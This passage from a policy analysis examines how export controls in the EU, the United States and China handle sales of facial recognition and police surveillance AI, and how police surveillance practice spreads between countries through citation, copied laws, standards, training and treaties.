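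Huawei's telecoms equipment can be up to 30% cheaper than its competitors', partly because of those subsidies. Chinese and other contracts have similar median values, but nobody knows how many cameras each contract covered, so the similarity doesn't rule out lower Chinese prices.

The Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua make nearly 40% of the world's surveillance cameras, according to Feldstein. The cost of making each camera falls as a factory produces more of them, whatever the law allows police to do with the images.

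Industrial capacity seems to matter more than lax rules, and other countries are a better test of this than China is. Permissive countries are common, but far fewer countries are exporters. Wakabi says none of the eleven African countries has a legal framework that properly balances security with rights, and *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*, by Nyabiage, reports that Chinese companies supplied equipment to all eleven. Germany came second in smart city deals despite having some of the world's stricter privacy laws, which suggests that strict rules are not a serious handicap. China also had a moderate export advantage in steam turbines and laser equipment, where privacy law is irrelevant, although its advantage in surveillance AI was much larger.

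Rules may explain part of that larger advantage. Police contracts helped Chinese companies develop more products, and the companies that won them became more likely to export, although few did. Rules may also affect scale, because a country that strictly limited police cameras would buy fewer of them, and its manufacturers would have a smaller home market to help them cut costs. Part of the apparent advantage of scale may therefore come from the lack of limits, but no study has separated the two. The trade data end in 2021, the year China adopted its personal information law, so they cannot show whether tighter rules on companies slowed exports.

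Lax rules are most likely to matter for products that a strict country would not let anyone develop. Huawei and Dahua have worked with the Chinese government to pilot software aimed at Uyghurs and meant to recognise emotions or ethnicity. A German company could not easily run such trials at home, even with a subsidy.

One sale, to Uganda, comes close to linking Xinjiang with an export. In 2015 President Yoweri Museveni formally received a small safe city system for Kampala from the Chinese ambassador, with 20 cameras at ten points. Carter and Carter quote development finance records that compare it to equipment that had improved city administration in Urumqi and "the efficiency of Uighur police". In 2019 Uganda's security forces contracted with Huawei for a $126 million facial recognition system. The records do not show that the comparison with Urumqi influenced that purchase, and by then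 Huawei's engineers were already working alongside the Ugandan police.

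## What export controls catch and miss

An export control could have stopped a sale like Huawei's facial recognition contract with Uganda's security forces. The European Union, the United States and China all control some exports, but they mostly let companies sell face-matching systems to foreign police without a licence. In the EU, that includes systems that its own police are rarely allowed to use.

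### Where the AI Act stops

Most of the bans in the EU's AI Act cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Act defines the first two by what happens inside the EU. If a French company builds software that predicts crime from people's personality traits and sells it only to a police force on another continent, it has not placed the software on the market or put it into service in the EU. If it never runs the software, it has not used it either.

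A company in Lyon breaks the Act's ban on face scraping if it scrapes the internet to build a face search engine for foreign police, because it uses the scraping software in France, but it can sell the software itself to the same police without breaking the ban. The Act covers imports much more broadly than exports, and can bind a foreign company if someone in the EU uses its system's results.

The gap is wider for live facial recognition because the Act bans police use of it but not its sale. Even a rule against exporting banned products would not cover it.

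In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to close part of this gap. Its draft would have applied the Act to EU-based companies that sell banned systems abroad. At that stage Parliament also wanted to ban live recognition in public places without exceptions, so the export clause would have covered those systems too. The final compromise with the member states dropped the export clause and kept exceptions for police. Amnesty International and other rights groups had campaigned for an export ban, arguing that a practice that violates rights in the EU also violates them elsewhere.

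That argument is hard to rebut for face scraping, which the Act bans for everyone. It is weaker for live facial recognition, because European police are allowed to use it to look for a kidnapped child. An outright export ban would deny foreign police a tool that European police can still use.

Opponents also say that other suppliers would fill the gap. Martin Beraja, whose research supplied many of the figures above, makes a version of this point in an interview for *The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025), an International Bar Association feature. He says that if China leads the technology and can meet the whole world's demand, liberal democracies can no longer settle the matter by regulating alone. But China made only a minority of the recorded deals with autocracies and weak democracies, so the other sellers together could have affected most of that trade, though the EU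 alone would have affected much less.

Federica D'Alessandra of the association's Rule of Law Forum wants international cooperation that includes the United States and China. She told Walker that the UN Arms Trade Treaty of 2014, which restricts weapons sales where buyers may commit atrocities, could be a model. China has joined the treaty, but the United States signed and never ratified it.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, would start with the countries that buy the systems. It wants regional groups such as the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN) to agree on principles for biometric surveillance. These would apply regardless of who supplied the system, but the governments most eager to watch their opponents are the least likely to adopt them.

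### The European dual-use regulation

A licence suits facial recognition better than a ban because officials can look at who is buying. The EU licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It rewrote the rules in 2021 and added provisions on surveillance. *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* (Wernick, 2023) traces these provisions to the repression that followed the Arab Spring of 2010–2012.

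Export controls work mostly through a control list. An exporter needs a licence for anything on it, including equipment that intercepts mobile phones, software that breaks into devices and systems that monitor internet traffic. Facial recognition is not on the list as such.

Article 5 of the regulation can reach surveillance items that are not on the list:

1. If the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, the exporter needs a licence.
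2. If the exporter's own checks show that the buyer intends such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
3. A member state may go further and require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion.

The clause covers only "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Spyware on a journalist's phone fits the whole definition, but a police camera on a shopping street fits almost none of it, because people can see the camera and it films the street instead of tapping a network.

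The European Commission tried to settle the doubtful cases in guidelines published in October 2024. Cameras that film people in public places fall outside the definition. Facial and emotion recognition do not qualify automatically, since people also use them to unlock phones or pass through airports. Software that analyses stored video could qualify, but only if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. The Commission treats surveillance as covert when the people affected cannot readily perceive it and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. It accepts that surveillance can be covert even in a public place, for instance if the police use the images for an undisclosed purpose.

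This test depends on whether surveillance is covert, which is a poor guide to harm. Palestinians in Hebron know that the cameras at Checkpoint 56 scan their faces, but they still have to pass the turnstile to get home. A police force that puts up signs beside its cameras makes the system less covert, and so easier for a European company to supply.

The duty to notify also depends on what the exporter knows. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of abuse does not trigger it, but a company may not deliberately avoid finding out. A vendor has little reason to notify if the buyer gives "public safety" as the purpose.

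The regulation requires the Commission to publish yearly information on licence applications for cyber-surveillance items, including destinations and decisions. Those figures leave out any sale of face-matching software if the exporter concluded that the software fell outside the definition and did not apply for a licence.

Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation also lets a member state require an export licence for any unlisted dual-use item on human rights grounds, even if the surveillance is not covert. A country such as the Netherlands could already use it for facial recognition, but this would put its own vendors at a disadvantage to those in neighbouring countries.

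### Three European sales to China

Amnesty International's 2020 report *Out of Control* identified three European companies whose sales to China needed no licence under the older rules. Morpho, a French company that later became part of Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition to Shanghai's police. The Swedish company Axis supplied cameras for Chinese police surveillance projects. Noldus, from the Netherlands, sold emotion recognition software to Chinese public security bodies and to universities in Xinjiang.

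Idemia replied that the Shanghai system was an older one that found faces in recorded footage and did not scan live video. Noldus said its software was a research tool and unsuited to mass surveillance. Noldus's reply is stronger, because a sale to a university does not show that police used the product on anyone. Idemia's distinction matters less, because a search of recorded footage can identify a protester as surely as a live scan can.

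The 2021 regulation would probably not have changed much. Axis's cameras would still fall outside the definition. The Shanghai system comes closest, because the guidelines mention software that analyses stored video, but the French authorities would have had to decide that Morpho designed the system for covert use. The regulation would have covered Noldus's software only if the company knew that the buyers intended to use it for repression.

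### American licences and blacklists

The United States has long required licences to export crime control equipment, on human rights grounds. The controls cover polygraphs, handcuffs, fingerprint equipment and automated fingerprint databases. Officials generally look favourably on applications unless there is civil disorder in the buyer's country or evidence that its government has violated human rights. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended licences to export such equipment to China.

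The crime control list omits facial recognition because the list is old. An American company therefore generally needs no licence to sell face-matching software to many foreign police forces, but needs one to sell them a fingerprint database. Both tools identify a suspect by comparing the body with a stored record, and a face is easier to capture than a fingerprint without the person's knowledge.

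In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed export controls on facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance or crowd scanning. The proposal excluded software that checks one person's face to unlock a phone or open a door. The package would also have tightened controls on sales to police and security agencies in countries under American arms embargoes. The department took comments until late September, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without adopting the rule. The rule would have had some of the same trouble as the European definition, because a vendor can sell one matching engine for both stadium entry and crowd scanning and describe it as a stadium entry product.

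Washington has acted more firmly against particular companies. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put eight Chinese technology firms, including Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime, on its Entity List, together with police bodies in Xinjiang, over the repression of Uyghurs. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the list. The listing restricts what these firms can buy, but it does not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to a police force in Africa.

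A listed company could also buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* explains that on 29 September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The department then delayed this change until 9 November 2026, according to MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal*. A control that began as a response to abuses in Xinjiang had become a bargaining chip in a wider negotiation.

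Import bans serve a different purpose. In 2022 the United States banned video surveillance equipment from Hikvision and several other Chinese brands, and Britain barred government departments from installing it at sensitive sites. Both governments feared that China might see the footage, which Hikvision says it cannot access. British councils can still use the cameras in ordinary public places.

D'Alessandra told Walker that Myanmar's military government built its surveillance system partly with technology from American, European and Israeli companies, despite limits on exports to the country.

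### China's draft of October 2026

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under restrictions. It works differently from the country's controls on goods. The catalogue is one of China's three main export lists, alongside two for dual-use items, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates it.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list (商务部, 2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of one of these technologies, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of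 its owner.

China's draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports would not stop most sales of surveillance tools, because the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the controls exclude such products. A Chinese company that installs cameras and face-matching software for a foreign police force is selling a product, so the controls would not cover the sale.

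The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten best. Face-matching software is normally thousands of times too small to reach the size thresholds.

A few surveillance products could still fall under the draft, depending on how officials apply it:

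- The draft would restrict large models trained on "important data" whatever their size, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports. A police collection of millions of faces might count as important data, but the software trained on it would also have to count as a large model.
- The draft would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state newspaper's report. 荣 adds that this applies to high-performance agents, so it might catch one built for Chinese police.
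- A police platform might include a restricted language model that officers use to search case files. Installing that model on a foreign ministry's own servers would count as a technology export, while access through a website or app would not.

In each of these cases the draft protects Chinese data, Chinese government systems or a technical lead. It does not address what a foreign police force will do to the people it watches. The ministry says it is worried about misuse, such as software that writes its own malicious code, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also promises easier terms for cooperation within the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, and support for developing countries, many of which buy Chinese policing systems.

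The existing catalogue reflects the same priorities. In the July 2025 version that CSET translated, its entry on information processing restricts exports of speech recognition for China's minority languages but does not mention face recognition. A Chinese company could therefore need permission to export software that transcribes Uyghur phone calls, but not to export cameras that pick out Uyghur faces.

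The new draft also responds to forum shopping. The Chinese developers of Manus, an AI agent, moved their headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy the business that December. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. 荣 attributes much of the push for the new controls to this case. The controls would require registration when a foreign buyer takes over the owner of a listed technology. Beijing acted quickly to stop a company from escaping its rules by moving abroad, but only because the technology was leaving too.

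### One sale under three sets of rules

Suppose the interior ministry of a country whose police often arrest peaceful protesters wants 500 street cameras and software that compares passers-by with a watchlist and searches stored footage. Companies from the Netherlands, the United States and China each offer the same system.

The Dutch company would find no entry for face matching on the EU control list. It would then ask whether its software counts as a cyber-surveillance item, and could answer no because the cameras are visible and there are public signs. The American company would not find its product on the crime control list. The Chinese company would be selling finished goods, which the technology catalogue does not cover. All three might need a licence for a component, such as an advanced chip or strong encryption, but officials would then examine that component and might never consider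 the watchlist.

The table shows what happens if the details change.

| Change to the sale | Dutch company | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry says it will secretly search footage for protesters | Must notify the authorities if the software counts as covert surveillance; they may require a licence | No general duty if the software is unlisted | No rule aimed at repression |
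| The police force is on the exporting country's own blacklist | EU sanctions may forbid the sale | Needs a licence, which officials may refuse | Depends on the listing; China has mostly listed foreign defence companies |
| The vendor runs the software on its own servers and sells access | Unclear whether it has exported anything | Usually not an export of the software | Outside the draft if it uses a restricted large model this way |
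| The vendor hands over the source code and the rights to it | Same test as for the software | Same test as for the software | Registration now, and perhaps a licence later, if the draft lists the technology |

The Dutch company faces the closest scrutiny, but only if it learns what the ministry intends. It could also sell its matching engine to a contractor in a third country that builds the full system. EU controls apply mainly when an item leaves the Union, so they would not usually cover the contractor's later sale unless a licence had set conditions. American controls can still apply when American goods are resold, but no licence would be required in this case.

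Selling access instead of software may become normal. Beraja told Walker that buyers of surveillance AI are contracting for a service, mainly data processing, even when the deal includes cameras. Export law developed around things that cross a border, and in these deals the only thing crossing it might be the buyer's own video. Yet a vendor that runs the matching on its own servers can see how often the police search and can end their access, which a licensing officer cannot do once the software is on the ministry's machines.

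## How one country's practice becomes another's precedent

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, but a police practice can spread to another country without any of these being exported. A minister can cite a foreign force that already scans faces, and an official can copy the wording of its rules. Two governments may also reach the same decision independently, so the table lists five routes and the evidence that would count for each.

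| Route | What crosses the border | Evidence that it changed the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Citing foreign practice | An example | Officials had no such plan until they learned of it |
| Copying a law | Wording | The later text repeats choices that its drafters could have made differently |
| Technical standards | A specification | A law or tender requires the standard |
| Police training and cooperation | Methods, contacts or data | A force adopts a method that it had not planned to use before |
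| International agreements | A commitment | A government or court gives the agreement as its reason |

### What French officials found abroad

In a note of 1 March 2024, France's interior ministry described video analysis in eight other European countries. The committee that evaluated the Olympic trial included the note as an annex to its report.

The British entry covers a trial at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, from October 2022 to September 2023. Transport for London initially wanted to tackle fare evasion, but it also wanted the software to detect crowd movements, crime and antisocial behaviour. Assaults proved difficult to detect because a passenger raising an arm could set off the alert. The ministry thought the trial had served mainly to refine the algorithms. Police visited outside opening hours and showed weapons to the cameras so that the software could learn to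 recognise them. Transport for London then said it was extending the system to other stations, so Willesden Green was a testing ground at least for the rest of the network. French law barred Wintics from using its own station footage to train its software.

Elsewhere, police had often started using the technology before the law provided for it. Belgian law allowed police to use algorithmic cameras only to read number plates, but since 2019 forces in Kortrijk and two neighbouring towns had used BriefCam, a product that searches video for, say, a person with a backpack and a blue coat. Slovenian police began using facial recognition on stored images in 2014 and had no law for it until 2019. The Dutch police were more cautious. They allowed only limited experiments from late 2020, adopted ten criteria for operational use in January 2023, and did not scan faces live in public places.

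The survey came ten months after parliament passed the Olympic law, so it cannot have influenced the original rules. It could have helped the case for the later extensions, but the 2030 Winter Games gave the government a separate reason to extend the rules.

Foreign practice can also be a warning. One member of the evaluation committee added an account of Evolv, an American company that sold AI weapons scanners to schools and tried them in New York's subway. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv for misleading customers about what the scanners could do.

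### Britain's nine years without a specific law

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017 under general policing powers. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued after the cameras scanned the crowd while he was shopping and again while he was at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had not properly assessed the risks to personal data or done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected the argument that scanning Bridges was disproportionate. Police could therefore respond to the ruling by writing better rules, and South Wales Police resumed its trials in March 2022.

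London's police rewrote their policy during a second case. In February 2024 their cameras matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. That May he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, the force then accepted that people could read its policy as permissive, and it stopped listing broad groups such as the "associates" of wanted people. The new policy, adopted in September 2024, allows live recognition in three situations:

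- at hotspots for crime or missing people;
- in protective security operations, including major events;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court upheld that policy. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the court's summary of the judgment, explains that the rules on watchlists, locations and authorisation now constrained officers as the Bridges ruling required. The judges also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since 2020.

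The judges decided only whether the policy was clear enough. The claimants did not argue that live recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the duty to consider equality. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this framing left significant questions open. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras, because neither bore on the policy's clarity. Big Brother Watch, which supported Thompson in seeking to appeal, says its expert evidence showed that the hotspot rule could cover the vast majority of London.

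In October 2025 a British appeal tribunal held that the country's data protection law could apply to the supplier Clearview AI, although its customers were then all foreign police and security bodies. The appeal tribunal sent the case back to a lower tribunal.

Meanwhile, police use grew. London's cameras scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, by Big Brother Watch's count. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras during the pilot, about 2,700 for each arrest. The force planned similar cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In November the force began a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' phones, according to Privacy International (2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office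 was also considering live recognition at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, sets out the government's plan for a law under which police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and ministers would write a binding code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses.

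William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but wanted to know which safeguards would be in the act and which only in the code, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The new rules are to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

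The plan would tighten the rules while use expands, since the government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The plan is also the clearest case of early use setting a precedent at home, and the Home Office cited the Croydon arrests to support it. After nine years of deployments, ministers were no longer asking whether police should scan crowds. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the main questions in its consultation were which technologies the law should cover, who could use them, when, and with what safeguards.

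### Who cites Britain

Ireland is the best-documented case of a government citing British practice. In May 2022 the justice minister, Helen McEntee, announced that she would let police use facial recognition to search recorded footage. She noted that law enforcement partners in Britain and the United States already used it. But the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (2025), a briefing for Irish parliamentarians, reports that Irish police had included facial recognition in a modernisation programme that began in 2016 and made it a priority in their 2019 digital strategy. British use may have made it easier for the government to defend a plan that Irish police already had.

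Opponents cited Britain too. The Law Society of Ireland's *Doubts expressed on garda use of facial recognition tech* reports that James Lawless, who chaired the parliamentary justice committee, quoted a finding that London's system had identified 80% of people incorrectly. The figure probably comes from a 2019 evaluation of the early London trials, in which researchers could confirm only eight of 42 matches. London's police now count ten false alerts out of more than 2,000. Supporters and opponents could both cite the same force, using figures from different years.

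The Irish plans have since grown. In 2023 the police commissioner, Drew Harris, told the committee that the force wanted only to search recorded footage. In January 2025 a new government promised live recognition as well, for terrorism, national security and missing people. The first bill covers only recorded footage and was before the upper house in June 2026. The government is preparing another that may add live use. The government's AI advisory council had recommended buying nothing until independent experts had tested the software in realistic conditions. The briefing also quotes the legal scholar Daragh Murray, who complains that people treat pervasive facial recognition as inevitable and so debate how to limit it instead of whether to allow certain uses at all.

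The French Senate devoted part of a May 2022 report to Britain, under the heading "the logic of empiricism". The senators explained the Bridges ruling and described how South Wales Police had restarted its trials. But they recommended a different route for France, a three-year trial period, according to Biometric Update's *French Senate seeks to protect against biometric surveillance*. The Senate later passed a bill on biometric recognition in public places, but the lower house had not adopted it by July 2024, when it received the text again. The senators treated British practice as an example, but it did not bring live recognition to France.

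Hong Kong's police cite Britain's cameras to reassure people about their own. *SmartView*, the force's page about its camera programme, lists the United Kingdom first among places where police use public cameras. In 2024 the police chief, Raymond Siu, pointed to Britain's 7.3 million cameras, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*. The force has also published a table showing 30.4 cameras per square kilometre in the United Kingdom and 1.8 in Hong Kong. The comparison is misleading because the British total is an estimate that includes private cameras, while the Hong Kong figure covers only the first 2,000 in the police scheme. The force now plans 60,000 cameras, or about 54 per square kilometre, well above the British figure.

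Siu's successor, Joe Chow, extended the argument from cameras to facial recognition. In February 2026 he said that many places already used it and that he hoped to adopt it within two years, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). But the force gives national security as the first purpose of its cameras, and Britain's example does not explain that. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras* describes the city as following mainland China, which is the better explanation. The references to Britain seem intended mainly to make the decision look ordinary.

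### Copying the wording of a law

Sweden followed the EU's AI Act much more closely than anyone has followed British practice. A Swedish law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets police use live facial recognition on conditions that closely match the Act's exceptions. The Swedish parliament's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition* lists the same four-year sentence threshold and the same 24 hours to apply for a permit in an urgent case.

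The Act almost certainly shaped this law, because EU countries may not go beyond its exceptions. The Swedish government also set up an inquiry to work out what the Act would allow, according to Biometric Update's *Swedish proposal tests AI Act’s live public facial recognition limits*. But the Act did not oblige Sweden to permit anything, so the exceptions to a European ban have also become a template for national permission. Sweden may have gone beyond those exceptions by letting a prosecutor issue the permit. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise police access to phone data, and a defendant could raise the same objection to a Swedish face search.

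Ireland has more freedom because some of the AI Act's policing rules do not bind it automatically. Biometric Update's *Ireland body camera bill prompts debate over use of recorded footage* reports that the Irish bill uses its own definitions of biometric analysis and identification, which differ from those in EU law, and that critics fear legal grey areas.

Laws that restrict police also spread. San Francisco banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston followed in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, passed a ban that September and extended it to private businesses in places open to the public. Baltimore adopted a moratorium in August 2021. Campaigners made copying easier by circulating model laws on police surveillance. But the French senators also credited the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, which gave many cities a shared reason to act at the same time.

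The senators doubted that these bans had changed much in practice. Boston's police chief had said before the ban that the force did not use the technology. Baltimore's moratorium did not bind the city's police, who then answered to the state of Maryland. They could still search the state's image database, which included driving licence photographs. A ban can spread widely when it requires so little change from the cities that adopt it.

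### Technical standards

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked documents from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards. The documents showed that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reports that critics thought some of the drafts were closer to policy recommendations than technical specifications.

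A standard can influence a country that never debates the technology. If a specification requires camera systems to record ethnicity, a ministry that copies it into a tender will buy that function, perhaps without noticing. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* explains that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia are more likely to adopt ITU standards as policy, and many of them also buy Chinese equipment. European and North American companies have more influence in other bodies, such as those that write internet and mobile phone standards.

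The leaked documents contained proposals, and the press reports did not establish that the ITU adopted them. The ITU had already approved requirements for "intelligent visual surveillance" in 2015. Its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into a law or contract. A police tender that cited one of these standards and required a function the force had not wanted before would be evidence for this route. Without such a tender, the documents show little more than an attempt to set a precedent.

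### Police training and shared databases

China's public security ministry hosts an annual police cooperation forum in the eastern city of Lianyungang. At the 2024 meeting the minister, Wang Xiaohong, promised to train 3,000 foreign officers over the following year. The ministry can use the forum to make such offers and show equipment to visiting police chiefs, but the forum does not pass binding rules. The number of officers trained also does not measure how their work changed at home.

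The Solomon Islands offer better evidence of a policing method spreading from one country to another. Chinese police there have introduced villagers to the "Fengqiao" approach, a Mao-era system in which residents help the authorities keep order. The trials have included household registration and fingerprinting. Local police probably would not have adopted that model on their own. But the project depends on registers and village meetings, so it does not show that training spreads AI.

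European police cooperation affects facial recognition more directly, through binding law. An EU regulation of 2024, known as Prüm II, adds facial images to the data that police can search automatically in one another's national databases. Other countries' police will therefore be able to search photographs of suspects that a force collected for its own use.

Police forces also develop tools together. Antwerp's police announced cameras meant to recognise violent behaviour as part of AEGIS, an EU-funded project to protect Jewish communities. The project's partners include Spanish police and the Romanian gendarmerie. If they later buy the same software, it will be hard to tell whether Antwerp set the precedent, because all three took part in the project.

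### What international agreements ask for

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. It requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty itself does not ban any use and leaves each government to choose its own measures.

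The treaty covers ordinary policing, but governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, but governments can exempt what may be the most intrusive systems from the treaty's specific duties, such as risk assessment. The treaty cannot explain the Irish plans, because the Irish government published the outline of its bill five months before the Council of Europe adopted the treaty. By August 2025, the EU had signed but not ratified it, and Ireland had not signed it.

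The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, adopted principles on surveillance in March 2023. They cover cameras combined with AI, internet controls and the analysis of large datasets. Under the principles, governments should have a legal basis for these tools, oversee them, guard against discrimination and avoid using them to suppress dissent. National security is accepted as a legitimate reason for surveillance, and because the principles are not binding, a member that invokes it does not need an exemption. Kenya belongs to the coalition and is one of Africa's larger buyers of police cameras. The United States chaired the group when it adopted the principles, and announced in January 2026 that it was leaving.

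An older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has had more effect because it has a court. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow's police had violated the convention by using facial recognition to find a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the metro. Russia had already left the convention, so the ruling did little for people in Moscow. But British courts must take such judgments into account, and the Bridges and Thompson cases both depended on the convention. It is the clearest example of an international agreement that judges have given as their reason for a decision on police AI.

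### The Brussels effect and a race downwards

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way strict EU rules spread through trade. A company that wants European customers must obey European rules, and if making separate versions of its product is expensive, it will sell the strict version everywhere. Foreign governments may then adopt similar laws, partly because their exporters already comply.

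The effect depends on the cost of maintaining two versions. Suppose a police software company would spend €1 million a year to maintain a version with live facial recognition for buyers outside the EU. Without that function, each contract with those buyers would bring in €300,000 less a year. With two such contracts, the company would lose €600,000 a year by leaving the function out, which is less than the cost of the second version, so it would sell only the version without it. With ten, it would lose €3 million, so it would keep both. In practice the second version may cost very little, because the company may only need to change a setting to switch the function on for one customer.

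Police buyers weaken the effect in other ways. They buy through individual contracts, so they can ask for the functions they want. The people whose faces the cameras scan are not the customers, so they cannot switch to another supplier. The police are also part of the state that writes the rules. In the UAE, for example, European data protection law shaped the rules for companies but not for the police.

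The opposite fear is a race downwards, in which countries weaken their rules to keep up with permissive rivals. Recent changes in Sweden and Ireland, and the French extensions, resemble such a race, but Sweden and Ireland both had domestic reasons, and Swedish politicians were under pressure over gang violence. Sweden is one of a growing number of European states that authorise live use, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. Countries compete on corporate tax because companies can move, but a police force cannot move to Sweden to use its law. Governments do compete for the companies that make the software, but nothing in the Swedish or Irish record suggests that this was the motive.

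Several governments have tightened their rules, which would be rare if countries were racing to loosen them. The AI Act barred most EU governments from permitting live scanning for minor crimes. Some American cities have dropped their number-plate camera contracts, and Hungary has removed the law behind its Pride bans. Britain is moving from almost no specific rules to a statute and a watchdog. Imitation explains the loosening better than competition does, because a government that already wants the technology can find a respectable country that uses it. Imitation is a weaker force than a race, and a court ruling or an election can interrupt it.
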